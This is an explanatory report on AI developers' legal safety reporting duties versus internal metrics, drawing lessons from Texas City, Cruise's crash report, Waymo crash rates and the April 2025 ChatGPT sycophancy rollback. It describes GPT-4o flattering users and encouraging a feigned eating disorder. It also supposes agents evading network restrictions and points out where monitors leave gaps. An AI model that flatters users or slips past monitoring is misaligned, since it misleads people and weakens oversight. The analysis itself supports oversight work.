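# Regulatory reporting and internal safety metrics at AI developers

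## What AI developers report by law and what they measure for themselves

The law requires companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to publish some safety information or report it to a public body. This obligation is called a reporting duty. The companies also take their own measurements, called internal safety metrics, to help them decide things like whether a new model is ready for release, or whether engineers should stop a program that has started doing things nobody told it to do.

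Legislators decide what goes into a mandatory report, which officials and sometimes the public read. Developers submit it when they release a model, after a serious incident, or on a fixed schedule such as every three months. Engineers and managers choose the internal metrics. They may look at them every day, and they can quickly drop any that turn out to be useless.

A bad figure also has different consequences in the two settings. A high rate of harmful answers on an internal dashboard can delay a release, start an argument or have no effect, depending on who sees it and what that person has the authority to stop. Under the American state laws, the state can seek a fine when a company fails to report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own published safety rules, but not merely because a model did badly on a test.

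Much of what an AI developer reports by law began as an internal measurement that someone at the company selected, summarised and perhaps redacted. So a company can meet every reporting duty while its managers rely on the wrong metric, and the official who reads the report will probably make the same mistake.

### The laws

California was the first American state with a law of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most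 of the design, including both thresholds. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the other two states do not, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, maintains a comparison of all four regimes.

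| Law | Firms covered | Documents required | Recipient | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Frontier AI framework, report with each model release, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The public for the framework and release reports; the Office of Emergency Services for the rest | 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation |
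| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement about ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | The public; the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
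| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions | Under the code: safety framework, model report before release, incident reports | The European AI Office; public summaries where risk control needs them | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

A frontier AI framework is the document in which a large developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It matters because, under the state laws, the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and must then abide by them.

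The American fines are small relative to the companies that would pay them. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European maximum rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with €10 billion a year in turnover could be fined €300 million. The three states also reserve these fines for large developers. In California, a smaller company with a very big model must report a serious incident, but the penalty section does not cover that company.

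Meta declined to sign the European code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the European guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a company that hasn't signed should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

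Most people will never read an incident report filed under any of the state laws. California exempts these reports and the summaries of risk from internal use from its public-records act. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The individual reports also contain fairly little detail. California's statute requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and a note on whether the company was using the model internally. An official could not learn from these items how often something similar had nearly happened, or what share of its systems the company was monitoring at the time. Signatories of the European code must supply more: a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, and any patterns found in monitoring.

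In California, New York and Illinois, the deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident start only when the developer knows of it, so they don't limit the detection delay, the time from an event to its discovery. They limit part of the disclosure delay, the time from discovery to telling the authorities, the public or the people affected. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident, a legal category defined mostly by death, injury or very large damage, within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that takes six weeks to notice an incident and one day to report it meets the deadline in all three states.

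*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy and give public bodies some means to verify companies' claims. That seems a fair reading, and it explains much of the law's design. A quarterly summary can inform next year's legislature, but it is much less useful to a manager who has to decide tonight whether to shut down a system.

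Congress could still override state AI laws. By late November 2026, federal attempts to do so consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, although one of its two sponsors has since proposed allowing stricter state laws.

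### What companies measure for themselves

Companies have a fairly free hand with internal metrics. The main types are these, with invented figures as examples:

- Pre-release test scores: a new model refuses 97 of 100 test requests for help with a chemical weapon.
- Rates of harmful answers: reviewers find dangerous medical advice in 3 of every 10,000 conversations with users.
- Monitor alerts: software that watches the company's AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, flags 12 suspicious actions in a day.
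- Monitoring coverage: the monitors examine 30 percent of everything the agents do.
- Detection delay: an agent opens a forbidden network connection on Monday morning, and the security team notices on Thursday morning, three days later.

A dashboard is a regular display of such figures that managers use to make decisions. The figures depend on one another, so a dashboard with only some of them can mislead badly. In the example of 12 alerts a day at 30 percent coverage, the true number of suspicious actions is around 12 / 0.3, or 40, if the unwatched activity resembles the watched activity. Suppose the company then extends its monitors to 90 percent of agent activity and the daily count rises to 30. The same calculation gives 30 / 0.9, or about 33. The alert count is now 2.5 times as high, although the estimated number of suspicious actions has fallen slightly. A manager who sees only the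 alert count will conclude that the new monitors made things worse.

The correction still assumes that the monitored activity is representative of the rest. Companies rarely choose at random what to monitor, and they may leave some activity unmonitored because it is new, fast or awkward to record, so the estimate of 40 could be far too low.

Incident counts also need a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as miles driven or agent runs. Five incidents in a thousand runs is a rate 10,000 times higher than five in ten million. A company whose use of agents grows tenfold in a year should expect more incidents even if each run has become safer.

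Pre-release tests, unlike the other types, assess a model before the public uses it. They are also the metric that feeds most directly into the legal documents. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and it can do so in the system card, the technical description that developers already issue with a release. SB 53 does not similarly require developers to publish alert counts, coverage or detection delay, though some of this may reach officials in a risk summary if the company thinks it relevant.

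### How a figure reaches a manager

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the organisation scholar William Ocasio tried to explain why companies respond to some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. He built on Herbert Simon's earlier point that people in organisations can think about only a few things at once. Ocasio argued that managers' actions depend on which issues and possible answers hold their attention, and that their attention depends on the situation they are in. The firm shapes that situation through its meetings, reports, budgets, job descriptions and rules about who may raise what with whom.

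Under Ocasio's theory, managers mostly act on what the firm's procedures put before them. If an agent tries to get round a network restriction, one company may record the alert in a log file that an engineer reads when something breaks. Another may automatically add the same alert to the agenda of a weekly meeting where the head of research decides what may keep running. Even if the people at both companies are equally conscientious, the theory predicts that only the second company will do much about it. On this view, escalation (passing a warning to someone with the authority to stop the work) depends at least as much on the route the warning takes as on the alarm itself.

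California law requires a large developer to let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents submit warnings anonymously. The developer must update the sender every month on the investigation and share the warnings and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a warning accuses a particular director, the company may keep it from that person. Illinois has the same rule, but New York's act has no equivalent. This is about as close as the state laws come to regulating what senior managers look at. Three months is a long time when a model can go from training to release in less, though companies may share warnings with senior managers sooner.

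Ocasio's theory is plausible but hard to test. An incident record shows when a monitor raised an alert, who received the message and what the company did next, but not what a manager noticed. The record looks much the same whether someone read a warning and judged it unimportant or never opened it. Telling the two apart would take meeting agendas, message logs and interviews. Any conclusion about attention inside AI developers based on incident records alone is therefore an inference, and sometimes a fairly weak one.

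### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred, from leading indicators, which measure the conditions that make harm likely. Deaths and injuries are lagging indicators, while overdue inspections, disabled alarms and untrained staff are leading ones. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, falls between the two. It is lagging in one sense, because it has already happened, but it also warns of an accident that could still happen.

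The standard example of what can go wrong with these numbers is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting a unit that raised the octane rating of petrol when they overfilled a tower about 170 feet tall with flammable liquid. The level gauge could read only the bottom few feet, and it indicated a slowly falling level while the liquid climbed past 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack and injured about 180.

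Before the explosion, the refinery's recorded injury rate was well below the average for American refineries. The rate covered ordinary workplace accidents such as falls, cuts, burns and strained backs, but BP treated it as a guide to safety in general. Two inquiries concluded that this was a serious mistake. One was by a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker, which BP set up on the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board. Its January 2007 report covered all five of BP's American refineries and distinguished personal safety, the prevention of everyday injuries, from process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The panel found that BP, like other companies, had judged process safety mainly by injury rates, and that this had badly distorted BP's view of the danger.

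The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, similarly concluded in its final report two months later that a low injury rate had given the company a false picture of the refinery. Three workers had died at the site in 2004 alone. Most earlier startups of the same tower had run with abnormally high liquid levels, and managers had not investigated them as near misses. The site's own safety plan for 2005 listed a death at the refinery within the next 12 to 18 months among its key risks. Surveys, audits and planning documents had recorded the dangers, but the injury rate was the figure that the company routinely reviewed. This fits Ocasio's account fairly well, although the investigators also blamed cost-cutting, and a tight budget can explain inaction even when managers are paying attention.

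Injury rates were a poor guide to BP's risk of a major accident, but its reliance on them was understandable. Ever since Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), many safety managers had pictured accidents as a pyramid, with a broad base of minor injuries under every death, which implied that cutting small accidents would also cut large ones. But a twisted ankle and an overfilled tower have different causes, and better handrails prevent only the first. An AI developer would make a comparable error if it took a low rate of harmful chatbot answers as evidence about what its agents do with access to the company's network.

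The Baker Panel recommended that BP adopt a combined set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and the Chemical Safety Board called for an industry standard. The American Petroleum Institute issued a four-tier standard in 2010. The top two tiers count leaks and releases by severity. The third counts challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve that had to open. The fourth measures day-to-day discipline, including whether inspections take place on time. The lower tiers are useful in large part because they count far more events, and a company learns little from a count that is almost always zero.

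A rising count of near misses may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report them, and the count alone doesn't show which. Reporting laws tend to leave near misses out. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that narrowed certain types of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. This spares companies a lot of paperwork over trivial events, but it also makes much of the required reporting a lagging indicator of very rare disasters.

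Another weakness of injury rates is that they appear to vary mostly by chance. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues examined the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, or roughly per hundred full-time employees in a year. Using 17 years of data covering more than three trillion working hours, they estimated that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate was random. They also found no clear association between a company's recordable injuries and its deaths.

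A firm with 1,000 full-time workers and a true rate of 1 recordable injury per 100 workers should expect ten such injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and will fall between 4 and 17 in about 19 years out of 20. The published rate will therefore vary between 0.4 and 1.7 even if safety at the firm doesn't change. A manager who is praised for 0.4 or reprimanded for 1.7 has mostly been lucky or unlucky. The noise is worse for rarer events, so a developer learns very little from a year without a catastrophe.

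Formal compliance can hide safety problems, just as a good injury rate can. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research by Juraku and Sugawara into Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety issues persisted there even though everybody was following the procedures, partly because the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues worry that the same could happen at AI companies that run their most capable models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The analogy is only suggestive, since a nuclear plant changes slowly and its engineers understand the physics, but if anything those differences make the AI case look harder.

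The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government starts to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, now known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The Chemical Safety Board found that the bonus scheme at Texas City used the recordable injury rate as its safety measure and had no measure of process safety. Staff could earn the reward by taking real care with ladders and gloves or by not recording a minor injury, but neither would have kept the tower from overfilling.

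Every metric on an AI developer's dashboard can improve more than safety does. If a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of test questions, the score will rise faster than the model's safety, because some of the adjustments fit only those questions. If managers want fewer monitor alerts, engineers can fix the behaviour that triggers them or make the monitor less sensitive, which is usually quicker. A team told to raise monitoring coverage from 30 to 90 percent will get there soonest by adding simple, low-risk activity first, and the unmonitored 10 percent may include the dangerous work.

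## Self-driving cars: the Cruise crash report and Waymo's crash rates

Companies that run self-driving cars have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, more than four years before California's AI law took effect. Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, left the worst part of a crash out of one of these reports. Alphabet's Waymo has used the same reporting system to build a safety record that outsiders can largely check.

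### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, collects the reports under a Standing General Order first issued in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies mainly to automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. Reporting requirements are lighter for driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision.

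A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control to a human moments before impact. For automated driving systems, the deadline depends on what happened:

- Within five days: someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing.
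- By the 15th of the following month: any other crash with property damage likely to exceed $1,000. Cheaper damage also counts if the automated car was the only vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. A lawsuit, customer complaint or press report counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois AI laws starts only when a developer has firmer grounds than these.

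The 2025 amendment gave companies more time to report crashes and cut the number of trivial reports. The original order required them to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021), and it had no $1,000 threshold. The reports are now more like police records, which also leave out minor crashes. A drop in total reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore have nothing to do with safety.

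A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The public can read these reports, unlike the AI incident reports filed in California. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened.

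### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the software mistook this for a collision with the side of the car rather than the front. The car therefore pulled forward about 20 feet towards the side of the road, with the woman trapped underneath, instead of staying where it was. She survived with serious injuries.

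Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise employees played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging. Transmission problems stopped some officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise then filed a written report with NHTSA that described the crash but left out the car's second movement and the dragging, according to prosecutors cited in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It also kept giving journalists an incomplete account. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the company's later 30-day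 report to NHTSA did mention the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, settled for $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), which means prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. The three payments total about $2.1 million, but losing its permits surely cost Cruise more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

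Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). In January 2024 they concluded that nobody at Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, and instead blamed failed leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). According to the news article *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*, the lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting press stories that blamed their car, rather than the hit-and-run driver, for causing the accident. This "myopic focus" led them to omit what their own car had done afterwards.

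This looks like the problem Ocasio described. More than 100 people at Cruise knew the relevant fact, so better monitoring would not have helped. The company's leaders were focused on who had caused the crash, and on that question the facts favoured Cruise.

A less charitable explanation is that the dragging was the most damaging fact for Cruise and its staff preferred not to say it aloud. Quinn Emanuel was not ideally placed to rule this out because, as Smith pointed out, its clients included both Cruise and General Motors. In the November 2024 settlement, Cruise also admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' finding ten months earlier.

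Cruise did report the crash itself, so a simple count of crashes would have been the same whether or not the company had mentioned the dragging. Counts are harder to distort by leaving out an embarrassing detail, but regulators also learn much less from them about what went wrong.

### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The company's detailed figures to March 2026, covering 220.6 million miles, are these:

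| Outcome | Waymo, vehicles in crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

A human benchmark is an estimate of how often ordinary drivers would crash in the same conditions, and constructing it is the hardest part of the comparison. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It then adjusts for location within each city, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Suppose Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles in a district where humans have 5 crashes per million miles, and 20 percent in one where they have 2. The right benchmark is 0.8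 × 5 + 0.2 × 2, or 4.4 crashes per million miles, even if human drivers split their miles evenly and average 3.5.

Severity matters when comparing crash rates because robotaxi companies report bumps that most motorists would never mention to the police. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both company reports and police records capture fairly well.

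NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. If so, the true human rate is 100/68, or about 1.47, times the recorded one. Waymo applies this correction to its injury benchmark but not to the other two. Without it, the human figure would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 73 percent.

It is easy to mistakenly compare a rate of crashes with a rate of vehicles in crashes. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles crashes as often as each of them did, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

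The newest peer-reviewed results come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The paper covers 56.7 million miles and compares 11 types of crash with human benchmarks. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists.

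### A worked comparison

The best independent comparison so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, started with the 1,692 reports that all companies with highly automated cars had filed under the federal order from July 2021 to December 2024. After the study removed the many duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes with a human driving and events that were not crashes, 736 remained.

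They then read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver. This approach removes crashes that humans would not have reported from the robotaxi total, whereas Waymo's adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

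Waymo's cars drove 49.957 million miles in the period. Human drivers in the same areas drove about 221,992 million miles and had 901,525 involvements in police-reported crashes, again without freeways. The rates per million miles are:

- Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28
- Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06

Waymo's rate of 1.28 was 68 percent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove, compared with Waymo's 64.

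A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. For a ratio of two counts, the usual approximation starts with the square root of 1/64 + 1/901,525, which is 0.125. Nearly all of this comes from the 64 because the human count is so large. Multiplying 0.125 by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the interval Teoh and colleagues report. If the researchers judged the narratives correctly, Waymo's true rate was therefore probably 60 to 75 percent lower than the human rate.

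Pooling cities can distort such a ratio, because Waymo and human drivers divide their miles among the cities differently, but the effect here is small. Multiplying each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and a reduction of 67 percent. In individual cities, Waymo's crash rate ranges from 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix to 3 percent above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes in about half a million miles.

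The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 7.25 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure is weighted toward the districts where its cars drive most and includes the correction for unreported crashes. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, with no correction. Waymo's comparison shows a 90 percent reduction in the city, while the independent one implies about 76 percent. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

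### Evidence from insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the researchers used claims because people report them more often than they report crashes to the police, and because the standards for reporting are more consistent.

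The later study covered 25.3 million miles. According to figures that Human Progress quotes, Waymo had 9 property claims where human drivers would have had 78, and 2 injury claims where they would have had 26. Those are reductions of 88 and 92 percent. But the injury estimate is based on only two claims. A Poisson interval around that count runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent. Both injury claims were also still open when the researchers wrote. Liability claims mostly reflect who was at fault, so they are less informative about crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo car.

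### Objections to the Waymo studies

Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote much of this research, and the company wants a good result. Waymo replies that it uses NHTSA's published crash reports, and that anyone can repeat the calculation by downloading its mileage and the identification number of each crash. Teoh and colleagues repeated much of it with their own method and also found a large reduction. They were not fully independent, because they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. Still, to mislead them, Waymo would have had to file false reports with a federal agency.

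Critics also object to the benchmark, since average human driving includes people who are drunk, texting or in old cars. Beating that average does not show that Waymo drives as well as an alert, sober person. Waymo answers that its studies are meant to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, where such drivers are common, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone. The Swiss Re study partly meets the objection with a second benchmark that leaves out old cars but still includes drunk drivers. It covers cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many with automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than this benchmark, according to Waymo (2024).

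Another difficulty is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes in the independent study. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by about as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall result, although empty cars probably account for some of the reduction in injuries.

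Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show much yet about their rate of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of human drivers being involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or roughly one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 such cases over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's count of zero is weak evidence of a lower rate. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would average about six. Waymo's cars would average about three if their rate were half as high, but human drivers would also have three or fewer roughly one time in six.

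Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. It includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse, where it had about 3 crashes against an expected 50. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A simulation the company designed itself is much weaker evidence than miles on the road. Fatal crashes may also have different causes from the minor ones that make up most of the record, as fatal and minor accidents did at Texas City.

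### California's counts of driver takeovers

Before robotaxis had driven enough miles for crash studies, journalists often ranked companies by takeovers, which California calls disengagements. The state required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report the miles they drove and each time the technology failed or the driver had to take control for safety. The measure is appealing because takeovers are far more common than crashes and might show a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

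But companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and their judgments could differ. A firm that tested on quiet suburban streets would report fewer takeovers than one that sent its cars through central San Francisco at rush hour, even with the same software. The measure also penalised caution, because drivers added to the total when they took control at the first sign of trouble but not when they waited to see whether the car would cope. A company aiming for a low count could tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.

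In its reports for 2022, Cruise claimed several times as many miles between takeovers as Waymo did. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared actual crashes in San Francisco and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Anyone relying on takeover counts would therefore have picked the wrong company as the safer one, although the samples were small (about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise) and the crashes included minor ones.

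### Why outsiders can check crash rates

Crash rates are easier to check partly because they are based on standard events, such as airbag deployments and hospital visits, which companies have little room to define for themselves. Damage is less clear-cut. Teoh and colleagues found that "minor damage" could mean many things in the narratives, and that companies had redacted part of nearly every narrative.

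Knowing the mileage matters just as much, but the federal order does not require companies to report it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 Cruise crashes that humans might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate because they lacked comparable mileage for Cruise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage, so it can cover every company that files reports. But it cannot show whether any of them crashes more often than human drivers do.

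*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how incident counts can mislead without mileage. American self-driving cars had about 1.9 times as many incidents with injury or property damage in 2025 as in 2024, but they drove about 3.3 times as many miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Total mileage was estimated from Waymo's share of the industry, which one source put at 49 percent and another at 68 percent. The higher reporting threshold of June 2025 may also explain part of the fall.

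Finally, other people keep records of the same crashes. Police attend some of them, and injured people and owners of damaged cars have good reason to file insurance claims. Teoh and colleagues checked their own judgements by looking for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 percent of the rest. Cruise also faced an outside check, since California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

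## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Crash investigators can count airbag deployments, but AI developers had no agreed way to count flattery when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, the model most users got by default, praised people extravagantly and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. One user asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

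OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and complaints began almost at once. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a computer outage. The other main source is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

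### From training to launch

OpenAI updates a model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes how the model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. At 40 percent, the flattering answer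 scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

The updated model then did generally well on offline tests, which use prepared questions, in mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured flattery, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, already discouraged it. The rival developer Anthropic had built a test for flattery in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

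OpenAI next ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Users preferred the answers from the version that staff called HH and were more likely to return the next day, four employees told the Times.

Expert testers also talked to the model to see how it felt to use, and some said it seemed slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says the testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Times account makes the launch look worse, because a named defect is harder to dismiss than vague unease.

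| Evidence before launch | Form | Result | Part in the decision |
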